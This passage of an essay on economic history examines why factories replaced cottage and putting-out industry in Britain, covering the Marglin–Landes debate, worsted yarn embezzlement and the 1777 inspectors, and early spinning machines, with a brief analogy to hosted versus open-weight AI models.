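# Why factories replaced cottage industry, and what that suggests about hosted and open-weight AI

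## Cottage, workshop and factory: what the dispute is about

Between about 1770 and 1900, much of Britain's manufacturing moved out of workers' homes and into factories, where the employer set the hours and watched the work. France, Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and the United States went through the same change at different speeds. Economic historians disagree about why it happened and whether it made these countries richer or mainly moved income from workers to owners.

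There are two broad, competing explanations for why factories replaced cottage industry. The technology explanation is that the new powered machines were too big, too expensive or too dependent on a central engine to use outside a factory. The supervision explanation is that employers could watch and direct the people inside a factory. The supervision explanation leaves open whether this raised total output or only the owner's share of it, and much of the heated argument is about that question.

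### A week at the loom

Under the putting-out system, a merchant gave materials to workers, who turned them into goods at home, and paid them a piece rate, a fixed sum for each finished unit. UC Davis' *Factory Discipline* (1999), a chapter for an economic history course, describes the working week that resulted.

On Saturday afternoon the weaver carried his finished cloth to the merchant's warehouse and collected his money. He took Saturday evening and Sunday off, and quite possibly Monday too, a habit so common that it was called keeping Saint Monday. He returned to the loom on Tuesday or Wednesday. By Thursday he was working long hours to have something to hand in, and some weavers worked through Friday night to finish a warp, the set of lengthwise threads on the loom. The merchant saw only the cloth. He charged a weekly fee to anyone who kept his yarn past the agreed time, because the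 yarn tied up his money, but a weaver who took out no yarn for a week paid no penalty.

The diary of Cornelius Ashworth, who farmed and wove near Halifax, gives an idea of his working days. *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (Thompson, 1967) quotes entries from 1782 and 1783. On a rainy day Ashworth might weave eight or nine yards. On the day he carried in a finished piece, he wove between four and five. On 24 December he wove two yards before eleven o'clock, then stacked coal, swept the kitchen roof and walls and saw to the muck heap until ten at night. In January he lost most of another day's weaving because a cow was calving.

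One methodical diarist may not be typical, but the UC Davis chapter reports sixteen weeks of output in 1845 from 120 framework knitters (stocking makers) who worked at home. An individual knitter's weekly output varied by about 54% of its average, while the whole group's varied by about 7%. If slack orders had caused the individual swings, the group's output would have swung too, so most of the irregularity must have come from the workers, whether through choice, sickness or other work.

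The historian Hans-Joachim Voth used court testimony to argue that Saint Monday had largely disappeared from London by 1800 and had perhaps never taken hold in the north. Tiratelli (2022), in *The Working Week in the Long Nineteenth Century*, checked this against the dates of 1,452 political meetings in northern England between 1790 and 1848. Depending on the period, between a fifth and nearly two fifths of them fell on a Monday, compared with the seventh expected by chance. This evidence is indirect, since a meeting shows only that somebody was free to attend, but it is hard to reconcile with Monday being a normal working day in the north.

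Outworkers could set their own hours, but not necessarily their terms. Many owed money to their merchant and could not easily take their work to another. Berg (1988) points out in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* that how hard a merchant could press them depended largely on how many other people wanted the work. Framework knitters fared badly in the East Midlands, where the labour market was flooded. In the early Lancashire cotton trade, workers were scarcer and had some hold over the middlemen, one of whom started with only a one-horse cart for collecting calicoes. The factory therefore did not replace a single cottage system, and it can compare well or badly with putting-out work depending on the district.

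### Sharing a roof

As machines became more expensive, workers who could not afford to buy one rented one, and as machines became bigger, workers also rented space for them in a shared building. Under this workshop system, workers chose their own hours and pace. By the 1840s, probably more than 30,000 English framework knitters worked this way, according to the UC Davis chapter. A knitting frame worth 120 shillings rented for one shilling a week, a gross return of about 43% a year. Because the rent was fixed, the owner had little reason to care how fast the knitter worked. Workshops stayed open for 14 to 17 hours a day. A lock manufacturer with 200 employees said that his people "came when they had a mind - went when they had a mind".

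Under the factory system, employers supervised the work itself as well as its product. They imposed factory discipline, which meant fixed hours and rules of conduct enforced with fines, lockouts and dismissal. One early cotton mill fined its workers for dancing and for looking out of the window. Employers applied such rules even to people on piece rates. In Belfast in the 1890s, 21 of 32 linen mills locked out piece workers who came a few minutes late. Much of the dispute is about why employers would punish piece workers for lateness when those workers had already lost money by arriving late.

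Neither size nor a central engine works as a definition of the factory. The lock manufacturer had 200 people under one roof and no set hours. Until at least the 1890s, Sheffield's cutlery grinders rented places at powered grinding wheels, for a charge that averaged almost a third of their net wage, and came and went as they liked. Factories also persisted after small electric motors made a central engine unnecessary, a point that Langlois, in *The Coevolution of Technology and Organisation in the Transition to the Factory*, takes from the economist Axel Leijonhufvud. Defining the factory by its machinery would also make the technology explanation true by definition.

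Langlois settles on supervision as the defining feature. The merchant used output monitoring, judging work by inspecting the finished product. The factory owner, or more often his overseer, used process supervision, watching and directing people as they worked. These two methods form one axis of a grid, and the location of the workers forms the other.

| | Workers concentrated | Workers dispersed |
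|---|---|---|
| **Process supervision** | Factory system | No system |
| **Output monitoring** | Inside contracting, workshop system | Putting-out system |

Langlois himself places inside contracting in the lower left. The contractor works on the owner's premises, is paid for output and often hires his own helpers. The workshop system belongs next to it, although an owner who lived on frame rents hardly needed to monitor even the output. One corner is empty because no merchant could supervise a hundred cottages at once. Inside each cottage, though, the master of the house directed his family and any casual labourers, which is why Langlois describes the coming of the factory as a change in who did the supervising. The master lost his independence, but his children had always worked under supervision.

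### Four explanations

Historians and economists have tended to disagree on two questions. The first is whether the factory produced more from the same inputs (efficiency) or made money for its owner by reducing what workers received (exploitation). The second is whether the new way of managing people was an invention in its own right (organisation) or a result of the machines (technology).

The economist Oliver Williamson attributes the factory's rise to efficient organisation, which saved on things like transport, stocks and quality control. The historian David Landes attributes it to efficient technology, and holds that only machines and engines could have beaten cheap cottage labour. The economist Stephen Marglin sees the factory's organisation as a means of exploitation. Marglin (1984), in *Knowledge and Power*, restates his essay of ten years earlier as the claim that capitalists divided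 up labour more for control than for efficiency that benefited everyone. Karl Marx agrees with Marglin that capitalists were the ones who gained, and with Landes that machinery was the cause. As Berg reads Marx, machinery let owners increase their surplus beyond the limit set by the length of the working day, and also gave them mechanical control over the workforce.

| | Organisation | Technology |
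|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | Williamson | Landes |
| **Exploitation** | Marglin | Marx |

The table is useful but simplifies the debate. Langlois, who prints a version of it, thinks Landes's position comes closest but that none of the four is quite right. In his account, larger and steadier markets made high-volume production worth investing in. That investment meant more fixed capital (machines and buildings whose cost does not fall when less is produced), which made it worth paying somebody to supervise. Clark (1994), in the journal article *Factory Discipline*, which shares its title with the UC Davis chapter, concludes that discipline succeeded mainly by getting more effort out of workers, who had in effect hired capitalists to make them work harder. The table has no cell for this view, in which workers are coerced but not exploited.

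### Where the explanations part company

The UC Davis chapter reports that employers tried the factory system in handloom weaving and hand framework knitting, and that it failed there until powered machines arrived. The technology explanation predicts this failure, because the employer had to pay for a building without gaining a better machine. If supervision alone were enough, an employer could have gathered hand looms into a shed, imposed rules and beaten the cottages decades before steam. The failure looks like a real problem for any version of the supervision explanation that leaves machinery out, but much less of a problem for a version in which supervision is profitable only once the machines are expensive.

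Power in the home would help distinguish between central power and supervision as explanations for the factory. Suppose a weaver can drive a loom in his own house, from a shared engine or an electric motor. If factories were necessary because of central power, home work should now survive, since the weaver has the machine without the factory's rules. If they were necessary for supervision, home work should still decline, because the employer cannot watch the weaver at home. A decline would not be conclusive, though, because the new loom might cost more than a household could raise.

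The sharpest test compares people on the same machine, some under supervision and some not. Here a little algebra from the UC Davis chapter helps. In a competitive labour market the wage an employer can pay is

w = v·e − F

where e is the worker's effort, v is the value of each unit of effort and F is the cost of the fixed capital the worker ties up. Take some invented numbers. A weaver adds 24 shillings of value a week on a loom that costs 6 shillings a week, which leaves 18. Get her to produce a third more and she adds 32 shillings, the loom still costs 6, and 26 are left. Output has gone up by 33% and the sum available for her wage by 44%. With no loom to pay for, both would have gone up by 33%.

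So harder work is worth most on costly machines. But a weaver who rents her loom and earns a piece rate has the same financial incentive, and she can work harder without an overseer if the extra money is worth the effort to her. If discipline existed to get effort that workers would not otherwise give, the average worker should produce more on a given machine under supervision, but not if discipline only kept workers in step with one another and with the engine.

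The chapter calls these two accounts coordination and coercion, and describes further differences between them. If the coordination account is right, a fine for lateness should roughly match what the lateness cost the mill, allowing for the chance of being caught, and discipline should appear in trades where work passes through many hands. If the coercion account is right, fines should be larger than that cost, and discipline should appear where there is a lot of fixed capital per worker, even if the work has few stages.

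None of these tests separates efficiency from exploitation. Extra effort can benefit both workers and owners, or only owners. To tell which, we need to know what happened to pay and how much workers minded the extra effort.

### What survival in a market proves

Disciplined mills took over the cotton trade, which was fiercely competitive. Competition weeds out firms that lose money, so the mills' success shows that they were profitable for their owners. It does not prove that they were efficient, though many economists would infer that it does.

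Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group of cottage workers produces goods worth 100 shillings after the cost of materials, keeping 70 and leaving the merchant 30. Under supervision the same people produce only 95, with 55 going to them and 40 to the owner. Total output is lower, but the owner gets more, so he will choose supervision if he can impose it. His workers' ability to leave for somebody who pays 70 should stop him.

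The UC Davis chapter relies heavily on that last step, with good reason in the case of Lancashire. In 1838 the parish of Manchester had 182 working cotton mills with 39,000 workers, and a cotton worker there lived within walking distance of at least 100 possible employers. A mill with pointless rules would have had to pay extra to keep its workers. This seems to rule out the crudest stories of exploitation, in which a lone employer dictates terms. However, if all the mills had the same rules, a worker could not avoid them by changing employers. Workers may also be unable to go back to the 70 shillings once machine-made cloth has lowered the price of handmade cloth.

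Even if an arrangement raised output, it may not have been the best one available. Langlois has no doubt that the factory was efficient, but he warns that an arrangement only has to work well enough in its surroundings to survive. Others might have worked equally well, and accidents of timing can decide which one takes hold. A mill's profit also leaves out the harm its hours did to the health of the children who worked there, except to the extent that their parents could hold out for higher pay to make up for it.

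### Two ways of supplying AI

Companies that supply AI models now choose between hosting them and publishing their weights, which raises a similar question. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who has them can copy and run them. With a hosted model, a company called the provider keeps the weights, runs the model and controls access to it. Customers send requests over a network, and the provider can monitor that use, refuse some of it or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for others to download, run and alter, and cannot see what they do on their own machines. As with the mills, the question is whether hosting spreads because large models need costly central machines or because it lets the provider supervise, and who benefits from the supervision.

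## Wool put out to cottages: stolen yarn and the inspectors of 1777

Marglin and Williamson disagree about who gained from the factory, but both count theft by home workers among the reasons for it. According to *Spinners and the Law* (Styles 2013), Marglin argued that employers' chief incentive to centralise production was embezzlement, along with the general difficulty of disciplining people at a distance. Embezzlement here means keeping or misusing materials that an employer supplied for the work. The evidence is unusually good for worsted, a yarn spun from long, combed wool, because employers in that trade persuaded Parliament to give them their own inspectors.

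### A hank with 35 yards missing

Worsted manufacturers gave out wool by weight to spinners, most of them women on piece rates. In Yorkshire in 1774, spinners outnumbered woolcombers and weavers by more than three to one. By 1790 manufacturers around Bradford and Halifax were sending wool 40 to 50 miles away, through agents who were often shopkeepers.

The spinner returned her yarn in hanks. A Yorkshire hank was usually 560 turns of a reel one yard round, so it should have held 560 yards. The number of hanks in a pound measured how fine the yarn was. A single type of cloth needed yarns ranging from 18 to 36 hanks to the pound. In the early 1770s, the rate for spinning 24-hank yarn was about 25% higher than for 18-hank yarn.

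A spinner could make a short hank by winding too few turns (false reeling) or by using a reel that was too small (short reeling). In June 1785, magistrates in south-west Lancashire convicted one woman of each offence on the same day. Betty Dagnell, a labourer's wife from Prescot, had used a proper reel but wound a hank 35 yards short. Ellen Atherton, a widow from nearby Huyton, had lost her employer 15 yards by using an undersized reel.

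If every hank in a pound of 24-hank yarn were as short as Dagnell's, the manufacturer would pay for 24 × 560 = 13,440 yards and receive 24 × 525 = 12,600. The missing 840 yards, at the proper fineness, would weigh exactly one ounce. The spinner can gain from this in two ways.

| | Hanks returned | Weight returned | True hanks per pound | Spinner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest work** | 24 | 16 oz | 24 | None |
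| **Keeps some wool** | 24 | 15 oz | 24 | An ounce of wool and 840 yards less to spin |
| **Spins coarser yarn** | 24 | 16 oz | 22.5 | 840 yards less to spin, and easier spinning |

Counting the hanks would not reveal either fraud. Weighing them would catch the spinner who kept an ounce, but not the one who spun coarser yarn. To detect that, somebody has to measure the yarn's length. Langlois says more generally that outworkers usually covered their thefts by lowering quality, because merchants could measure quantity more easily.

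How much this mattered depended on the cloth. Makers of woollens, which used short, carded wool, worried mainly about missing wool. The same family often carded and spun it, and the waste and oil from the work made theft harder to detect. Uneven yarn mattered less to them because the raised surface of their cloth hid the threads. In most worsteds the threads stayed visible, so uneven or coarse yarn spoiled the look of the cloth.

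### Catching the spinner

People in the trade disagreed about whether manufacturers could check the yarn themselves. In Norwich, weavers bought yarn from yarn masters, who employed the spinners. In a dispute that reached Parliament in 1693, the yarn masters said that it was physically impossible to check everything, and that dismissing a spinner was useless because another master would take her on. The weavers replied that checking was easy and that the yarn masters knowingly allowed the fraud. Styles thinks each side had a point. The yarn masters could have checked more than they did, but a strict master risked losing his spinners and had little reason to be strict while short yarn still sold.

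Under ordinary criminal law, a spinner who kept wool had not committed larceny, because the owner had legally given her possession of it. The owner could sue for damages, but a few ounces of wool worth pence hardly justified a lawsuit. Parliament therefore created separate offences that local magistrates could try quickly and cheaply. Essex manufacturers obtained such a law against false and short reeling in 1609, and an Act of 1703 covered the whole country. It set a fine of double the damage, or fourteen days' hard labour and a whipping for anyone who could not pay.

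Short reeling had been a punishable offence everywhere for more than seventy years before the Act of 1777, but employers lacked someone to find the offenders and the nerve to prosecute them. In 1764 a group of Yorkshire manufacturers tried to solve both problems through a subscription scheme, and hired at least two inspectors. A York newspaper reported eighteen convictions over that year and the next, probably a fraction of the total. But any manufacturer could stop subscribing and attract spinners by letting short hanks pass. By 1776 the inspections had collapsed, and manufacturers in general reportedly dared not prosecute "for fear of becoming unpopular among the spinners and losing their work".

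The Worsted Act of 1777, which covered Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire, dealt with this by making all worsted manufacturers pay for inspectors. The inspectors' salaries came out of a tax refund that manufacturers received on the soap they used, so nobody could save money by dropping out. A general meeting of manufacturers elected a committee, which chose the inspectors and directed their work, and magistrates licensed them. The inspectors rode regular circuits from village to village and kept written records, methods that the excise service had developed for collecting taxes. By 1791 similar Acts applied to nearly a third of the counties of England.

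A second Act of 1777, aimed at embezzlement more generally, made convictions easier. Godfrey (1999), in *Judicial impartiality and the use of criminal law against labour*, explains that in an ordinary larceny case the prosecutor had to connect the goods with both the accused and their rightful owner, which was hard to do with a bag of waste wool. Under the second Act, workers found with suspect material had to prove that it had not come from their work or be convicted. Inspectors searched suspects' houses, and two magistrates decided the outcome without a jury.

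Godfrey's statistics come from a later period, when most of the accused worked in mills, but they give some idea of the effect of this burden of proof. The committee won 82.4% of its cases between 1844 and 1876, while Bradford magistrates convicted in only 64% of simple larceny cases between 1865 and 1870. Godfrey thinks the wording of the law explains the high conviction rate better than bias does, which seems right, although under a law that favoured the prosecutor this heavily, a biased magistrate would have changed few verdicts. At least one magistrate was a manufacturer in 77% of the committee's cases, so manufacturers may have been convicting one another's workers. Yet when both magistrates belonged to the committee, the conviction rate was only 72.7%, though there were just 22 of these cases and committee members may have been taking care to look fair.

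### What the convictions measure

The inspectors greatly increased prosecutions. Styles found eight convictions in total for false and short reeling in Cheshire in the five years from 1770 to 1774, and an average of 56 a year from 1778 to 1782. The West Riding of Yorkshire had well over 200 in 1780 alone. One magistrate there, Henry Wickham, averaged 182 convictions a year between 1777 and 1781, according to research that Godfrey cites.

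The figures measure policing, since fraud by Cheshire's spinners had presumably not increased 35-fold. They suggest that much fraud had previously gone unpunished, but they don't show how much yarn manufacturers were losing or how much of that loss the inspectors prevented.

The inspectors monitored output and had police powers. They could measure a hank and search a house, but nobody watched the spinner at work. That may have been enough for this fraud, since a short hank was itself evidence. East Anglia's experience suggests the same. Yarn masters there copied Yorkshire's subscription scheme in 1768, and reported convictions rose from one in 1766 and none in 1767 to 18 in 1769 and 27 in 1770. In 1774 the region's MPs had the penalty for a first offence reduced to five shillings, on the grounds that harsh punishments discouraged prosecutions and put honest people off spinning. Employers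 who had a good chance of catching offenders could rely on lighter penalties.

East Anglia also managed without compulsion for years, while Yorkshire's voluntary scheme failed. Styles attributes this partly to the Norwich weavers, who insisted on inspection and could credibly threaten to buy elsewhere, since about a sixth of their yarn came from Ireland by the 1770s. In Yorkshire, where the trade was growing and used little Irish yarn, the spinners were harder to replace. Distance made fraud possible in both places, but whether employers acted against it depended on how easily they could replace the spinners.

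### Williamson's three savings

Williamson argued in 1980 that the factory was an efficient way to organise work, and Langlois describes three of the savings he had in mind. Materials that stay in the building are harder to steal. An overseer can spot bad work while it is being done. The owner also needs smaller stocks of half-finished goods. If spinners and weavers each work at their own pace, the weavers need a pile of yarn so that they do not run out, but an owner who sets the pace can keep that pile small.

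Williamson ranks the factory ahead of both the putting-out system and inside contracting on the need for stocks of unfinished work, since contractors who share a roof but keep their own pace still need piles between them. Berg draws a longer-term benefit from his account, that an owner who had reorganised production under one roof could see where a technical improvement might be made.

The argument about the cost of holding stocks looks weak for textiles. If yarn waits eight weeks longer under putting-out than it would in a mill, and borrowed money costs 5% a year, the delay adds about 0.8% to the cost of the yarn. These figures are invented, but Langlois cites a calculation by Clark that such costs were unimportant in the factories of the period. Stocks may have mattered more in other trades. Langlois also mentions a study in which Buttrick attributes much of the decline of inside contracting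 in American gun-making to stocks.

The most damaging reply to the argument about theft comes from the economic historian S. R. H. Jones, who pointed out that merchants knew about the theft and allowed for it in what they paid. If a merchant expects to lose a penny's worth from every pound of wool, and pays a penny less to have it spun, the theft costs him nothing, because the stolen wool has become part of the spinner's wage. Some merchants also recovered money by paying in goods instead of cash.

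Events in Yorkshire before 1777 fit this rather well. Manufacturers who were short of spinners competed for them by tolerating short hanks, much as they might have by offering higher piece rates. The Worsted Act then looks more like an agreement among employers to stop competing in this way than a defence against thieves. Unless piece rates rose to compensate, the inspectors were cutting the spinners' real pay, and part of the manufacturers' gain was a transfer from the spinners. We cannot tell from conviction records how large that part was.

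Jones's argument works less well for quality. A manufacturer can recover the price of an ounce of wool by lowering the piece rate, but that does not turn 22.5-hank yarn into the 24-hank yarn the weaver needs. Yorkshire manufacturers were moving into finer cloths after 1750, just when good yarn was hardest to get. Paying everyone less also gives honest spinners a reason to cheat. Of Williamson's three savings, the one on quality checks seems to me the most likely to have been large in worsted.

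### Would theft have paid for a factory?

In most trades, the difficulty of supervising cottage workers probably did not outweigh the advantages of putting-out. Styles, in *Embezzlement, industry and the law in England, 1500–1800* (1983), found historians almost unanimous that this difficulty, and embezzlement in particular, was the system's main disadvantage for employers. But putting-out also gave the merchant cheap rural labour, and he had hardly any fixed capital to pay for when trade was slack.

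Merchants could also gather hand workers into a building just to watch the materials. Langlois notes that they did so when the material was especially valuable, like Spanish wool, or when quality was an especially serious problem. Such workshops were rare while putting-out flourished, which suggests that losses on ordinary wool cost merchants less than preventing them this way would have.

Langlois also argues that embezzlement was not a serious problem until the later eighteenth century, when demand for yarn began to outrun what the cottages could supply. He draws on Landes, who thinks merchants responded to rising costs by indirectly cutting piece rates, and that workers made up the difference by taking more material.

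The worsted evidence supports the link with demand but not the date. Essex and Norwich employers were already complaining about short reeling in the early seventeenth century, when their industries were growing quickly and spinners were scarce. Yorkshire's first public complaints came in 1764, after a wartime boom. If rising losses were enough to bring about factories, some should have appeared during the earlier boom. Instead, it led to new laws and to searches by the weavers' guild. Scarcity was also not behind every crackdown, since the East Anglian campaign of 1768 began after the Norwich trade had stopped expanding.

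Comparing cotton with worsted also counts against the idea that theft drove employers towards factories. Styles calls false and short reeling by employees peculiarly a problem of the worsted trade, and cotton had it badly only for a time in the mid-eighteenth century. If theft had been the reason, worsted spinning should have moved into factories first. But cotton moved to machine-spun yarn soon after the 1760s, while worsted spinners worked by hand until powered spinning arrived at the end of the century.

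Factories did not end theft either. Godfrey's *Law, factory discipline and 'theft'* (1999) disputes the assumption that mill overseers quickly stamped it out, and finds that employers relied heavily on the criminal law until the 1850s. The worsted committee's inspectors, whose job was originally to police cottages, prosecuted about 184 workers a year between 1844 and 1853. The industry was much bigger by then, so the rate of theft may well have fallen. But the committee evidently thought its inspectors were still worth paying for, and kept them until the 1960s.

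The best case for giving theft a larger role is Soderlund's *Resistance from the Margins* (2006), a study of Yorkshire's hand spinners. He argues that the limits of policing helped push manufacturers towards new machines and new ways of organising the work, so the spinners' pilfering contributed to the loss of their own occupation. Theft is a plausible contributing cause, but in cotton the reeling problem faded as yarn from the spinning jenny and the spinning frame replaced hand-spun yarn. This suggests that theft and bad yarn mainly gave employers a reason to want machine-spun yarn, rather than a reason to want an overseer.

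## Cotton spinning mills: machines or bosses?

English inventors produced three successful spinning machines in the 1760s and 1770s, and people worked two of them at home. The first cotton mills used the third, Richard Arkwright's water frame. Marglin (1974), in *What Do Bosses Do?*, argued that such mills replaced home spinning because they gave the owner control over the work. Landes (1986), in *What Do Bosses Really Do?*, replied that the mills succeeded because of their machines and engines. Most later work on the question starts from this exchange.

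### Jenny, water frame and mule

To make yarn, a spinner draws out a loose rope of fibres until it is thin, and twists it so that it holds together. On a spinning wheel she makes one thread at a time. In about 1764 James Hargreaves, a Lancashire outworker, built the spinning jenny, which made several at once. One hand-turned wheel drove a row of spindles while a sliding bar drew out all the threads together. The early jennies had 12 to 16 spindles and fitted into a cottage. According to Berg, hundreds of people copied them, and they spread through Lancashire as machines for women working at home. By 1780 some jennies had 100 or 200 spindles and were too big for a cottage, although one person could still work each machine.

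Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, replaced the spinner's hands with pairs of rollers. Each pair turned faster than the one before, so the cotton stretched as it passed through, and a spindle at the end twisted it. The frame ran continuously, and its attendant mainly supplied cotton and joined broken threads. The frame's yarn was strong enough for warps, while the softer jenny yarn suited the weft, the threads that run across the cloth.

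Samuel Crompton's mule, finished in 1779, combined Arkwright's rollers with a moving carriage like the jenny's and made fine, strong yarn. The first mules were small enough to work by hand at home, but later ones were much longer and ran on water or steam power in mills. Even there the spinner kept some independence. Langlois describes master spinners in Lancashire who used the owner's mules, power and cotton but worked for a piece rate, an arrangement close to inside contracting.

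| | Home use | Mill or workshop use |
|---|---|---|
| **Jenny** | 12 to 16 spindles, turned by hand | 100 spindles or more |
| **Water frame** | Possible on a small scale, but Arkwright did not license it | Units of 1,000 spindles, driven by water |
| **Mule** | Small early machines, turned by hand | Long machines, driven by water or steam |

Berg quotes the historian Richard Hills, who concludes that cottagers could have used Arkwright's water frame much as they used the jenny. The frame in Arkwright's patent was a small machine with a handle, and a replica in London's Science Museum spins well when somebody turns it. The usual explanation for his mills, however, is that the frame needed more power than people could supply. He started in Nottingham with horses, and in 1771 began building a water-powered mill at Cromford in Derbyshire. Hills suspects Arkwright realized that people would copy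 a cottage machine in private and that he would lose control of his patent. By licensing the frame only in units of 1,000 spindles, he made it economic only with a water wheel.

The licence terms are a fact, but the motive is Hills's guess. The replica shows that a small frame works, but not that a cottager could have made a living with one. Arkwright lost his patent in 1785, and after that anyone could have built small frames for cottages. Berg argues that this did not happen because people no longer thought of the machine on that scale. That is possible, but many people in Lancashire had built their own jennies, and sixteen years is a short time for all of them to forget that a frame could be turned by hand. A simpler explanation is that large water-powered frames spun more cheaply.

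### Who worked in the mills

In 1788, two thirds of the workers in 143 water-powered cotton mills in England and Scotland were children, according to Saylor Academy's *The First Factories*. By 1835, people under 18 made up 43% of the cotton mill workforce in the two countries. The share fell partly because children who had started in the mills became experienced adult workers.

Water-powered mills had to stand beside fast rivers, often far from any town, so their owners had trouble finding workers. Some took on parish apprentices, pauper children whom local officials bound to an employer for a period of years. This labour was cheap but not always good. Landes cites testimony that James McConnel, a partner in one of the largest cotton firms, gave to an official inquiry in the early 1840s. The firm had acquired a country mill worked by apprentices, and let these young women choose between leaving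 and staying on for wages. It did so for practical reasons, since the women were unhappy and rebellious, and sang revolutionary songs on the march to and from work.

Children from ordinary families had usually worked for relatives in the cottages, but a parliamentary report of 1816 shows that only 11.6% of the children in Preston's mills were employed by a parent, brother or sister.

Mills may have used so many children for several reasons. Andrew Ure, a nineteenth-century champion of the factory, thought it nearly impossible to turn anyone past puberty into a useful factory hand, because adults would not give up their irregular habits. This fits Marglin's view that control was the owner's main problem. Another possible reason is that children saved mills money on wages. Ralph Mather, a critic of the machines, complained in 1780 that a few children and an overlooker could do the work of ten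 adults. Berg adds that children's small, quick fingers were good at joining broken threads, a skill employers used without paying for. Any of these reasons could explain the high proportion of children, so it does little to help us decide between them.

It does matter for the question of exploitation, because parish apprentices had no legal right to leave. The usual defence of the early mills, that workers could leave a bad employer for a better one, does not apply to them.

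### Marglin's pins

Marglin wrote the essay in the summer of 1970, and it circulated at Harvard before an abridged French translation appeared in 1973, according to Tinel (2004), *À quoi servent les patrons ?*, a French edition with a long introduction. It became a standard text for the radical economists who came out of the American protest movements of the 1960s. Marglin was arguing partly against the economist Paul Samuelson's remark that in a perfectly competitive market it makes no difference whether capital hires labour or labour hires capital. If that is true, it is puzzling that capital nearly always hires labour.

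Marglin begins well before the factory, with Adam Smith's pin workshop. Smith claimed in 1776 that a man working alone could not make 20 pins a day, while ten men who divided the work made 48,000. He gave three reasons. Each man became more skilful at his own task, nobody wasted time switching tasks, and people who focused on one operation thought of machines to do it.

Marglin accepts that changing tasks wastes time, but denies that avoiding this waste requires specialists. If changing tools takes ten minutes, a man who did it for every pin would make very few, but if he spent all of Monday drawing wire and all of Tuesday cutting it, he would lose only ten minutes a day. With his wife and children to help, he could take a large batch of pins through every stage and sell them himself. Marglin also thinks that such simple tasks took little time to learn, so a worker soon became as dexterous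 as he could be. He doubts that a life of making pinheads encouraged invention, and Smith himself wrote elsewhere that such work made people stupid.

In Marglin's view, it was efficient to separate the tasks but unnecessary to give each worker only one of them. He argued that employers limited workers to one task because it made the employers indispensable. A worker who made only pinheads couldn't sell pins himself and had to sell the pinheads to whoever assembled the pins. The merchant kept to himself the knowledge of where to buy materials and how to sell the product, and could charge for it.

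### From the cottage to the mill

Division of labour gave the merchant control over the product, but outworkers still decided when and how hard to work until the factory took that choice away. The factory half of the essay, which Nichols (1980) reprinted in *Capital and Labour*, explains why merchants found the outworkers' freedom so inconvenient. In an invented example, a spinner who wants to earn six shillings a week has to spin twelve pounds of yarn at sixpence a pound. If the merchant offers eightpence because he needs more yarn, she can stop after nine. Eighteenth-century employers constantly complained about such behaviour and called it laziness. Marglin calls it a preference for leisure and points out that it is consistent with standard economics.

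He concludes that the factory could cut costs without being technologically superior, that is, without getting more output from the same inputs. Suppose a weaver works 40 hours a week at home, weaves 20 yards and earns ten shillings. In his employer's shed, on the same loom, he works 60 hours, weaves 30 yards and earns twelve. Each yard still takes two hours, so the employer's wage cost falls from 6 pence a yard to 4.8 only because the weaver works more hours at a lower hourly rate. That saving may well pay for the shed.

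Many defences of the factory ignore this distinction. It works best for cheap equipment like a handloom. If the weaver's machine is expensive, running it for 60 hours instead of 40 cuts its cost per yard by a third, which is a real saving in an input. In a mill full of water frames, longer hours could raise efficiency even if nobody produced more per hour, though that gain has to be weighed against the burden on the workers.

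Marglin cites several employers who brought workers together without new machines. In the Yorkshire wool trade, Benjamin Gott ran a large factory for 25 years from 1793 and never used power for spinning or weaving, yet seems to have made a satisfactory profit. Peter Stubs gathered scattered filemakers into his works at Warrington to supervise them. Cotton employers also put handlooms into sheds. The Forest of Rossendale in Lancashire had at least thirty weaving shops between 1815 and 1830, and a few sheds elsewhere had as many as 150 or 200 looms. Marglin reasons that the sheds must have been profitable, and that the looms cannot explain the profit because they were no different from those in weavers' cottages.

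Marglin accepts that factories later had better machines, but he thinks this was largely a result of the factory system. An inventor could hardly tell which of thousands of cottagers were copying his machine, while a mill was easy to find and sue. Inventors therefore had more to gain from designing for mills. Marglin thinks the state could have rewarded them in another way, as Parliament did when it gave Thomas Lombe £14,000 instead of renewing his patent on silk machinery, which had earned him £120,000 in fourteen years.

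### Landes's answer

Landes argues that employers do contribute something. If they made so much money while contributing nothing, he asks, why wouldn't workers hire the machines and expertise themselves and keep the profit? He starts, like Marglin, with the division of labour, but relies on a point that Charles Babbage made in 1832. A craftsman who makes a whole article has to be skilled enough for its hardest step, and his employer pays for that skill even while he does the easy ones. Splitting up the work lets the employer buy exactly as much skill as each step needs. Landes sees this as a large part of what an entrepreneur does.

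Berg agrees with Landes about this, and quotes an example from the eighteenth-century writer Josiah Tucker. In Birmingham, a man stamped metal buttons while a child put each one in place and took it away. The man earned at least 14 pence a day and the child at least a penny, and together they stamped at least twice as many buttons as the man could have done alone. Two men working separately would have cost 28 pence for the output that the man and child produced for 15.

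That is a big saving, but on these figures nearly all of it comes from the child's low wage, since the two people made about as many buttons as two men would have made anyway. Landes and Marglin could both cite the example, because they mean different things by efficiency. Landes counts a method as efficient if it does the job for less money, even by using cheaper labour, while Marglin requires it to produce more from the same inputs. Much of their disagreement about the division of labour comes from this difference.

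Landes also defends specialisation by arguing that setting up for each new task did take time. Repetitive work may not have inspired the people doing it, he adds, but it showed others which movements a machine could copy. He denies that merchants had to force the system on craftsmen. In watchmaking, craftsmen specialised and the more enterprising of them became merchants, because somebody had to get all the parts made and sell the watches. A report from the end of the eighteenth century put the number of workers who contributed to a single watch at 150, though Landes thinks this is probably too high.

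Landes accepts that employers wanted control, and Marglin took much of his material on discipline from Landes's own earlier book. But Landes argues that wanting control was not enough to make factories succeed, because cottage labour was so cheap that no employer could beat it just by putting workers in a building and watching them. He says factories succeeded only once they had "the machines and the engines". If the early mills had not had forced labour, he argues, they would have paid whatever it cost to find workers and still made money.

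He gives several reasons why inventions continued to favour factories. Factories had more money, their higher wages made saving labour more worthwhile, new buildings let owners install better equipment, and an owner who saw the whole process could tell what needed improving. Landes thinks patents mattered much less than Marglin supposed, because most of the gains came from small improvements that nobody could have patented. Berg agrees with him about patents. Birmingham's small metal workshops took out more patents than any place outside London until the 1850s, and Arkwright could not stop people copying him even when they built mills.

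However, defending the entrepreneur is not the same as defending the overseer. Langlois credits the economist Peter Temin with noticing that radical critics call both of them "boss". Finding customers and deciding what to make may well be necessary work, but it does not follow that a spinner produces more yarn when someone watches her.

### Three awkward cases

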